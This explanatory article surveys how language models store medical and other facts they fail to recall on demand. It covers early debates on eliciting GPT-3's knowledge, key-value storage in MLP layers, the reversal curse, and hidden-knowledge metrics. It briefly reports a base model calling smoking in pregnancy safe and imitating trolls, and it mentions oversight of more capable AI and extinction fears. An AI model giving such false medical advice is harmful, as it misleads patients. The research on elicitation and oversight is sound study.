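# Why a language model may hold expert knowledge that cannot be called up on demand

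## The problem: a model that knows medicine but cannot simply be told to use it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. To do this well for a large part of the internet, it has to learn much of what people write about, including medicine. But it may not use that knowledge when someone asks a medical question, because it also learned from jokes, quarrels, advertisements and badly informed forum replies, and patterns from any of these may shape its answer. Researchers use the word *elicitation* for getting a model to show knowledge or an ability it already has.

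### The exchange of March 2021

The medical version of the problem comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In March 2021 she wrote about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. She thought GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, and certain prompts (the text a user gives the model to continue) brought out hints of this. But by default it played what she called "a strange improv game", continuing the prompt as some random internet user might.

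She asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get it to give the best health advice it was capable of, and how they could tell whether it was doing so. She saw this as a small-scale way to practise for a broader problem, because people will sooner or later have to supervise, or have good grounds to trust, systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything. Her proposals worked mostly from outside the model, through human feedback. One example was "sandwiching" the model between people who know less than it does and experts who know more.

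Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who commented on her draft, wrote that GPT-3 had "a great store of medical knowledge", but that nobody knew where that knowledge was, or how to make the model apply it internally instead of some other pattern it had stored. He saw prompting as an elaborate dance in which people present their task as a text whose likely next words are the answer. This takes a lot of human labour, and the user still can't be sure that the model won't imitate an internet troll despite the best prompt anyone could write. He was therefore more hopeful about work that looked for the knowledge inside the system and got the system to apply it than about asking which external forces would make a solid black box think more about healthcare. He cared about this because he expected everyone to die if AI systems are still this opaque when they surpass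 people.

This was a preference, and Yudkowsky did not reject outside methods entirely. He spoke well of a 2020 OpenAI project that used human judgements to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The project did not work directly on the model's internals, but it had at least found a more effective way than usual to influence the model from outside.

Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, agreed with him about looking inside models, and called transparency research on language models the most valuable direction within ordinary machine learning. But he worried about the medical example, because good medical advice takes a lot of medicine-specific engineering, and a team could do all of it without learning how to get a model to tell people everything it knows. He would have preferred that researchers work on truthful answers in general. Cotra replied, and Hubinger conceded, that a call for honesty would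 draw people towards errors they could easily spot, whereas the hard case is a model that can add to what they know.

Cotra also liked the idea of transparency, but she associated the word with tools that examine a network roughly as neuroscientists examine a brain, and she doubted that these would scale to situations where people lack the concepts the model is using. For example, an obstetrician can search a model for the fact that smoking harms a fetus because she already knows this. If the model had picked up a pattern that no doctor has noticed, she would not know what to search for and might not recognise it if she found it.

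But the same ignorance hurts the outside route. In the discussion that followed, John Wentworth, another researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), argued that people who cannot judge advice will reward advice that looks good. He compared them to a business owner who needs a contract and knows no law. The owner can hire a lawyer, but the lawyer does not know what the owner wants, and Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract. People have had centuries to solve that problem. Cotra thought it was too early to say how hard the AI version would be, since few had tried to solve it. Research on "eliciting latent knowledge" later took up her open question of how to tell whether a model is doing its best.

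### How a language model arrives at an answer

Yudkowsky's complaint is easier to assess with an example question, such as "Is it safe to smoke during pregnancy?", and some idea of how a model processes it.

The program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another (from "pregnancy" to the question mark, for instance), and a part called an MLP, a small network that works on each position by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out how these parts communicate. Every position has one running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer reads from it, computes something and adds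 the result back in. After n layers the residual stream is therefore a plain sum,

x_n = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n,

where x_0 is the vector of the original token and f_i is whatever layer i has added. What one layer writes stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them actively deletes it.

At the start, the vector holds little more than the identity of its token. By the final layer, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, a single multiplication by a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program converts these scores into probabilities for each possible next token, such as "No", "Yes", "I" or "My". It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again to get the next one.

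A model's *parameters*, or weights, determine what each layer does with its input. GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. Training set their values by repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a document. They don't change after training, so they are the same for a question about smoking as for a cake recipe. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and the residual stream consists of them. Whatever GPT-3 learned about tobacco and pregnancy is always in its parameters, but whether any of this reaches the activations behind a given answer, and shifts the scores of "No" and "Yes", depends on the text the model is processing. Yudkowsky was therefore asking both for a way to find the knowledge in the parameters and for a way to bring it into the activations on demand.

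A *base model*, such as the original GPT-3, has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes Cotra's "improv game" account of such models more exact. To predict what people write, a model has to represent their beliefs, aims and style, and so it learns to simulate characters, which the paper calls personas. Training favours the reply that is most likely given how the document begins, whether or not it is medically correct, and on the web that document could be a midwife's leaflet or a thread full of bad advice. When asked about smoking in pregnancy, GPT-3 gave "Yes, it is safe" as one of its answers, although warnings to the contrary are so common in print that it had almost certainly absorbed them.

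A base model can serve as a rough assistant if the prompt looks like a conversation with a helpful one. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 setup that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. A more thorough method is *post-training*, a later round of training that changes the parameters to make accurate, helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. On their account, which they are unsure is complete, this mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the base model already had. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the result to a character in a story that the AI generates. If the account is roughly right, post-training makes a well-informed character the default, which helps a great deal with the smoking question, but it does not let anyone select a body of knowledge in the parameters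 and have the model apply it.

### Three things that "it knows" can mean

People who say GPT-3 "knows" smoking is dangerous in pregnancy may mean that the information is somewhere in the parameters (storing), that the model can produce it under some condition (producing), or that a person can make the model produce it at will (directing). Much of the disagreement about what models know comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

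Even the weakest claim, that the model stores medical knowledge, is less clear than it sounds. In the discussion of Cotra's proposal, the alignment researcher Abram Demski described two ways a model might hold medical information. It might have a fairly good picture of the facts, along with a picture of how various kinds of people get them wrong. It could then write as a confused patient while internally representing the disease that the patient has. Or it might store everything together, with the truth as just another thing people say, in which case nobody could extract the truth without already knowing which part it was. Demski expected Cotra's project to work to the extent that GPT-3 separated fact from distortion. In 2021 nobody could settle this from the model's answers, because both arrangements would produce much the same forum posts.

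Producing answers is easier to test. GPT-3 was given 48 short descriptions of patients, each preceded by one solved example. Its top three suggestions included the right illness in 88% of cases, compared with 54% for lay people who could search the internet and 96% for physicians. This supports Cotra's guess about internet strangers, at least for naming the illness. GPT-3 correctly judged how urgently the patient needed care in 71% of cases, no better than the lay people at 74% and well below the physicians at 91%.

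A model's score on medical questions can depend on how it is prompted, even when its parameters stay the same. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) tested several versions of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Codex, a version with extra training on program code, scored 52.9% in this comparison. It was then given five worked examples and prompted to write out its reasoning, and 100 sampled answers to each question were pooled. With no medical training in between, its score rose to 60.2%, just over the pass mark of 60%. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning or from averaging out slips, rather than from recalling facts it couldn't reach before.

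More telling evidence comes from their closer look at InstructGPT, another version that had been through post-training. A medical expert read 50 of its written chains of reasoning, 34 of which ended in a wrong answer. Of those 34, 22 still contained correctly recalled medical knowledge, and 29 contained a faulty reasoning step. The recalled fact may not have been the one needed to answer the question, so this does not prove that the model had all the knowledge it needed. But it does show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks medical knowledge.

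A right answer can also mislead, because it may be luck. A program that guesses at random on a four-option question has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Producing the right answer under some condition is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless luck is ruled out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) rules it out with two thresholds on P(q), the probability that a model with given parameters solves question q. Below a threshold ε, very close to zero, the question is out of the model's reach. Above a higher threshold δ, the model solves it reliably. Between the two, the model sometimes gets the question right but can't be counted on to do so. A test of knowledge must also keep the answer out of the prompt, since the model could otherwise succeed just by reading it there.

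With these exclusions, producing means that P(q) exceeds δ under some condition. Directing also requires that someone can choose that condition beforehand, without having the answer, and that the choice works for questions nobody has tried yet. A researcher who tests a hundred prompts against an answer key and keeps the best one has shown that the model can produce the answers, but she must try that prompt on new questions to find out whether she can direct the model. A patient at home has no answer key for choosing a prompt this way.

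The definition of a capability in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) comes nearer to directing, because it averages over prompts. Let m(M; q, p) be the score of model M on question q with prompt p. The model has the capability if the expected score over a whole range of questions and prompts,

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

stays clearly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. The same work calls a capability *latent* if prompting, or intervention in the activations, can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A good deal hangs on the range of prompts. Averaged over everything that a worried person might type, GPT-3's medicine could fail this test, and averaged over prompts by people who had studied the model it might pass. Cotra's complaint was about the distance between those two results. Yudkowsky would not have been content with a pass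 on the second, since the people who wrote the prompts would still not know which of the model's stored patterns had produced the answer.

Unlike GPT-3, today's assistants use their medical knowledge by default when someone asks a plain question. On a set of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 outscored doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May 2026, scored close to the company's strongest models of the time on health evaluations. Good default behaviour does not solve the rest of the 2021 problem, which is how to tell whether an answer is the best the model could give, and how to find a particular piece of knowledge inside the model and make the model apply it.

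## How facts are stored in the weights and looked up

Since about 2020, researchers have worked out a fairly detailed account of how a language model gets from a name to a fact about the thing named. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from sentences about companies, landmarks and athletes, but a drug can illustrate the process just as well. Given "Ampicillin belongs to the class of drugs called", a model should continue with "penicillins".

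### From the name of a drug to its class

The missing word comes after "called", so the information the model needs to predict it has to reach that last position. "Ampicillin" is several positions earlier and starts out as only a few word pieces, perhaps "amp" and "icillin". Some part of the model has to add the information that this is an antibiotic and a penicillin.

Much of that information comes from the MLPs, which many papers call feed-forward layers and which hold about two thirds of the parameters in models of this design. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can write such a layer, apart from a constant, as

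MLP(x) = f(x · k_1) v_1 + f(x · k_2) v_2 + … + f(x · k_m) v_m,

where x is the vector at the current position. Training sets the vectors k_i, called keys, and v_i, called values. The product x · k_i is a single number, which is large when x points in much the same direction as the key, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x · k_7 comes to 5 for "ampicillin" and to −2 for "aspirin". The layer then adds five times v_7 at the position of "ampicillin" and none of it at the position of "aspirin". If v_7 raises the scores of words such as "antibiotic", this pair of vectors holds a small piece of pharmacology.

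To find out what activates the keys in a real model, Geva and her co-authors took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. For each key they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages ending in the same word, and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in its key's top passage only about 3.5% of the time, though this was thousands of times more often than chance.

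Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a particular fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter forerunner of GPT-3, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then ran each sentence again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name, which tended to stop the model from giving the right answer ("Seattle"). In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the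 middle layers respond to a subject's name by producing properties the model has memorised about it.

A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there to the answer. They described three steps, which would go roughly like this for ampicillin:

1. MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the drug to the vector at the last token of its name.
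2. Information about what the sentence asks for, here a drug class, moves to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention carries the matching attribute from the drug's name to the last position.

The first step retrieves several attributes, though the sentence needs only one, because each position receives information only from earlier positions. When the model processes "Ampicillin" at the start of the sentence, it has no information about whether the rest will be about the drug's class, dose or side effects.

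Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. To test the first step, they translated the vector at the end of a name into its 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of such words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when they switched off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention in those layers.

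To study the other two steps, they stopped the last position from drawing on the name, which cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers, so information about the question reaches the last position before information about the name. In 68% of cases, the model's eventual answer was the top word in what some attention layer wrote to the last position. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name, so attention selects an attribute as well as moving it.

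Both teams used only facts that the models got right, so this account covers only successful lookups. It also leaves some doubt about where the facts are stored. In 30% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% of those in GPT-J, the parameters of an attention component already linked the subject to its attribute, so part of the knowledge lies outside the MLPs.

### How far this holds in newer models

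Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these tests on 17 models from several families. The GPT and Llama models they describe in detail behaved much as earlier work would predict, with early MLPs mattering most at the end of the subject's name. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs, though one of the tests showed this only after they switched to a stronger intervention that blocks a component's output completely. The theoretical constructions in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) suggest that families might differ because either an MLP or attention can pick out the requested attribute if the subject's vector contains them all.

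A study of drug names supports the broad outline. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how two open seven-billion-parameter models get from a drug's name to its class. From about layer 2 to layer 10, the activations that mattered most were at the last token of the name. In later layers, they were at the final position, where the model gives its answer.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two Llama-based models, the strongest effects within the name of a drug class came from its middle tokens. Meng and colleagues had found the last token of a name decisive, but the tasks differed. Khwaja and colleagues asked which of two compounds belonged to a class, and changed the class in the question (from "vasoconstrictor agents" to "bronchoconstrictor agents", for instance). Their result may reflect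 how a model reads the name of a class more than how it gets from a drug to its class.

### Why the knowledge depends on its cue

An MLP stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value, and a value has an effect only when the current input resembles its key. A pharmacist can search a drug database by name, class or side effect, but there is no equivalent way to list everything an MLP stores about penicillins. One can only feed the model a text and see which keys respond. If the text doesn't produce the right vector at the right position, the value isn't retrieved, even though it is still in the parameters. Each layer also runs only once per token, in a fixed order, which is part of the reason models have trouble with questions that need two facts in sequence.

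It can be hard to tell what the cue is. If a model says that ampicillin is a penicillin, it may have learned this about ampicillin, or it may have learned that "-cillin" goes with penicillins. Mo and colleagues separated the two with invented names. "Dimicillin" has a made-up stem and a real ending, and "dimiglimto" is made up throughout. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the right definition of the drug class in a multiple-choice question. The share of its apparent knowledge of ampicillin that comes from the ending alone is then

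(p_dimicillin − p_dimiglimto) / (p_ampicillin − p_dimiglimto),

averaged over ten sets of invented names. They calculated this for 653 real drugs, along with similar scores for the stem and for the whole name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ending dominated for 206 drugs and the whole name for 157. For 250 drugs the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from a made-up word.

The ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, because the World Health Organization standardises many of these endings. But relying on the ending can also lead a model to recall facts about the wrong drug. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, gave the antihistamine antazoline the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo relied more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training text. A model may therefore identify a drug's class correctly by using a pattern that would produce the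 same answer for a made-up drug with the same ending.

### One wording or several: the invented biographies

If knowledge is a response to a cue, what a model can recall depends on which cue it learns in training. This is hard to study with real facts, because the internet may contain the test question along with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order, beginning with something like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

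The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies, until it could predict the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. Then they trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. It had memorised the biographies of the second half too, and had seen plenty of questions in the same format, but its average accuracy was 9.7%. Even that somewhat overstates its ability, because much of the average came from birth dates, which always came straight after the name and which it answered correctly 33% of the time.

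A larger model did not help. One with 682 million parameters, which went over the biographies 1,350 times, did about as badly on the people in the test half, whatever settings Allen-Zhu and Li chose for the question training. Changing the biographies did help:

| Biographies per person in training | Average accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|
| One, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five, different wordings, fixed order | 41% |
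| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, different wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The facts were the same in every row, so Allen-Zhu and Li looked for what had changed inside the model. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read one property from a model's activations, at several points in a biography. In the model trained on one version, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, and not from the person's name alone. A question contains only the name, so it lacks the rest of the text the model relied on. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.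 Shuffling stops the previous sentence from being a dependable cue, which also explains why shuffling alone did more than rewording alone in the table.

Two other changes made the facts available. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography each. When only some people, the "celebrities", had several versions, accuracy also rose considerably for those who had only one. The second result is encouraging for medicine, because thousands of differently worded pages on diabetes may help a model recall a rare disease described in a single case report. These experiments did not show this for diseases, however.

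The invented biographies are much tidier than the web, and the models were tiny by present standards. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) still uses the same design, on the grounds that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. The web already presents well-known medical facts in varied forms. Warnings about smoking in pregnancy, for example, appear in many wordings and orders. The facts most at risk are those that appear many times in the training data but in only one form, such as those in a paragraph that hundreds of sites copy from the same leaflet.

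### The reversal curse

Even if a model has seen a fact worded in many ways, it may be able to recall it in only one direction. If a model learns from a textbook that measles causes Koplik spots, small white spots on the inside of the cheeks, a student who asks it for the signs of measles will get the right answer. But the model may not be able to name measles when a doctor who has just seen the spots asks what causes them.

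Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named this failure and measured it with invented facts. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 facts with 30 paraphrases each, all of which put the description before the name. The model then gave the right name for a newly worded description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. With facts taught name first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Bigger models and more data made no difference, and neither did adding other facts in both orders to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

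They also found signs of it in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and post-training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals. But Llama models without such post-training had the same problem.

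The reversal curse affects facts a model has to retrieve from its parameters. GPT-4 can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so it does not lack the logic. In the key-value picture, training on "Measles causes Koplik spots" adjusts the parameters so that "measles" leads to "Koplik". This may explain the curse, because getting from "Koplik" to "measles" would need a different key and a different value, which that adjustment does not create.

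Not every medical statement is true in reverse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against testing models on those that aren't. Measles causes fever, but a model that diagnosed measles from every fever would be wrong. Koplik spots are a fair test because they indicate only measles.

Later work has narrowed the curse a good deal by showing that it depends on how a model is trained. Models that learn to fill gaps using the text on both sides largely escape it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), one such model, GLM, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, and a new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. *Exploring the reversal curse and other deductive logical reasoning* reports that BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, is immune. (BERT-style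 models have their own weakness, though. In the invented-biography experiments they could extract an attribute only if it was a single word or several independent ones.)

Ordinary left-to-right models can also get better at reversed questions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' answers to such questions by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. They point out that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Koplik spots are well known enough that some texts name measles first and others name the spots first, but the signs of an obscure metabolic disorder may appear only after its name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also got left-to-right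 models to reverse facts by changing only the training data.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little sign that models trained with both-sided objectives keep a single record of a fact that serves both directions. Their activations looked as if they had stored two separate entries, and reversal worked only if training had explicitly made the model predict the first item as well as the second. The remedies seem to add a second cue rather than free the fact from cues altogether. The strongest models still have the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that they did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones, even though they could recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list equally well for both.

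### What it means to say where the knowledge is

An experiment can show that changing the activations in layers 2 to 10 changes a model's answer when it is asked for the class of ampicillin. This doesn't establish that the fact is stored in those layers, and another question about the same drug might depend on other layers. Nor does a successful edit to the weights show where a fact is stored. Geva and colleagues noted in 2023 that other researchers had changed a fact by editing weights away from where tracing placed it.

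In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) used four methods to try to locate medical knowledge in five models. In Llama 3.3 70B, they located symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, diseases in layers 0–5 and possibly 27–37, and drugs in layers 15–45. The exact boundaries are not very reliable, because three of the methods mark whichever layers score highest and would mark some layers even if the knowledge were spread evenly. The overlap between the ranges is more informative than their boundaries. Most of the medical processing seems to happen in the first half of the model, but the same layers handle symptoms, diseases and drugs, along with every other subject.

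Within each layer, many key-value pairs contribute to the output. In the small Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 pairs. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual pair. It is therefore a simplification to say that v_7 means "antibiotic". As *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains, models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Researchers call this superposition.

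Facts may still rely on somewhat different weights from other abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited models' weights to suppress text the models had memorised word for word. The edit also made the models worse at recalling facts, but they could still find a fact in a passage they were given, and their general logical reasoning remained intact. However, they also became worse at arithmetic, so the edit had not isolated weights used only for facts, let alone only for medical facts.

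Before training a model, developers can set aside some of its weights for one subject. In the method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), texts on biology update only the reserved weights, so developers can later erase those weights to remove much of the model's knowledge of biology. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so a text about ampicillin can change the same weights as a football report.

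## Measuring the gap between what is stored and what is produced

Nobody can list what a model's weights store about ampicillin, so researchers need indirect evidence to estimate how much of that knowledge goes unused. They can compare what the model writes in different contexts, or examine its activations while it processes a possible answer. Two studies with several authors in common each use one of these approaches to define the gap between stored and produced knowledge, and the gaps they define are different.

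### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues use only what a model writes, so their method also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. They take facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things. One example question is about Erika Nordby, a Canadian toddler whose heart stopped for two hours because of hypothermia.

To find out whether a model has stored a fact whose key term is "hypothermia", researchers would give it the Wikipedia text up to just before that word. In one task the model continues the text, and in another it answers a question placed at the end. Both contexts are close to what the model probably processed in training, so a right answer is good evidence that the fact is in its parameters.

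They then ask four questions without the Wikipedia text. In two direct questions, they name the girl and ask for the condition, and in two reverse questions, they describe the condition and ask who the girl is. They ask each kind once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language.

The model answers every question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. If c_q of them are correct and i_q are incorrect, the question's grade is

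g(q) = c_q / (c_q + i_q).

Evasive or partly correct answers don't count either way. With a threshold τ of 0.5, the two definitions are:

- A fact counts as *encoded* if g(q) > τ for at least one of the two tasks that include the original text.
- A fact counts as *known* if g(q) > τ for all four questions that leave it out.

*Recall* is the step between encoding a fact and knowing it, in which the model produces the encoded fact when someone asks in other words or from the other direction. At least one success with the original text is enough to show that the fact is encoded, but a model that knows the fact should be able to answer all the questions about it, however they are asked.

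Many models can also write a stretch of text for themselves before they answer, which researchers call thinking. Calderon and colleagues ask the four questions both with and without it. They never allow it in the encoding tasks, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts. Every fact ends up with one of five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the models:

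| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
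| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### What 13 models could recall

The full test covers 2,150 facts and 13 models, with more than four million marked answers. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. When these models give a wrong answer about something on Wikipedia, they have usually stored the fact.

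Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model bigger mainly improves encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and as a share of those, recall failures fell from about nine in ten to about four in ten. The largest model was therefore also much better at recalling the facts it had encoded.

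Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts almost as reliably as popular ones but recalled them less often. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. If medicine follows the same pattern, a model may have stored the signs of a rare metabolic disorder almost as reliably as those of diabetes, yet fail much more often to recall them. GPT-5 also showed the reversal curse, recalling 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed.

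When models trained to think did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps them retrieve stored facts. Thinking also helped most where recall was worst. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests would count as having encoded 99% of the facts and as knowing only 66%, although it has no special difficulty with recall. Real results are not independent, but the strict rule clearly widens the gap. GPT-5 failed the direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had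 encoded, and failed at least one of the four questions for about 35%. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. A doctor has reason to prefer the strict test because she needs to get from a disease to its signs and from signs to the disease.

The method also assumes that the models processed these Wikipedia pages in training, which outsiders cannot check for GPT-5 or Gemini. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) could check this for OLMo 2, whose developers published the training data. For rare facts in that data, the models' activations separated right from wrong with a score of 84%, while the models expressed the facts only 54% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so the 30-point difference is not the size of the gap, but they support the finding that rare facts are often stored but unused. Ye and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as the models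 got larger.

### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from the problem that any single answer depends partly on luck and on the wording of the question. They therefore ask how well a model ranks all the plausible answers. Let S(q, a) be a score for answer a to question q, computed from the model in some way. If Ω is the set of all pairs made up of one correct answer a and one wrong answer b, then

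K_q(S) = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs in Ω).

K_q is therefore the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly. For a whole fact, K is the average of K_q over different wordings of the question. A model knows the fact perfectly, according to that score, if K = 1.

Suppose the question is "Which disease causes Koplik spots?" and there are five candidate answers, two correct and three wrong. The scores here are invented:

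| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubella | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Measles | Yes | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Scarlet fever | No | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chickenpox | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rubeola (another name for measles) | Yes | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. By output probability, "measles" ranks above scarlet fever and chickenpox but below rubella, and "rubeola" ranks below all three. Two pairs are in the right order, so K = 2/6, or about 0.33. By the probe's score, both correct answers rank above all three wrong ones, so K = 6/6 = 1. The model would most often say "rubella", although its activations contain enough information to rank measles first.

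Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score T gives a higher average K than the best external score, by a margin Δ large enough to rule out chance:

average K(T) > max over external S of average K(S) + Δ.

The study used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second corrects this product for length, since longer answers otherwise score lower. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model says yes when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

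The study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: who someone's spouse is, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. It tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. In 64% of cases, none of these matched the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

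In one case, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Output probability ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, P(True) ranked 5, and the probe ranked all 8.

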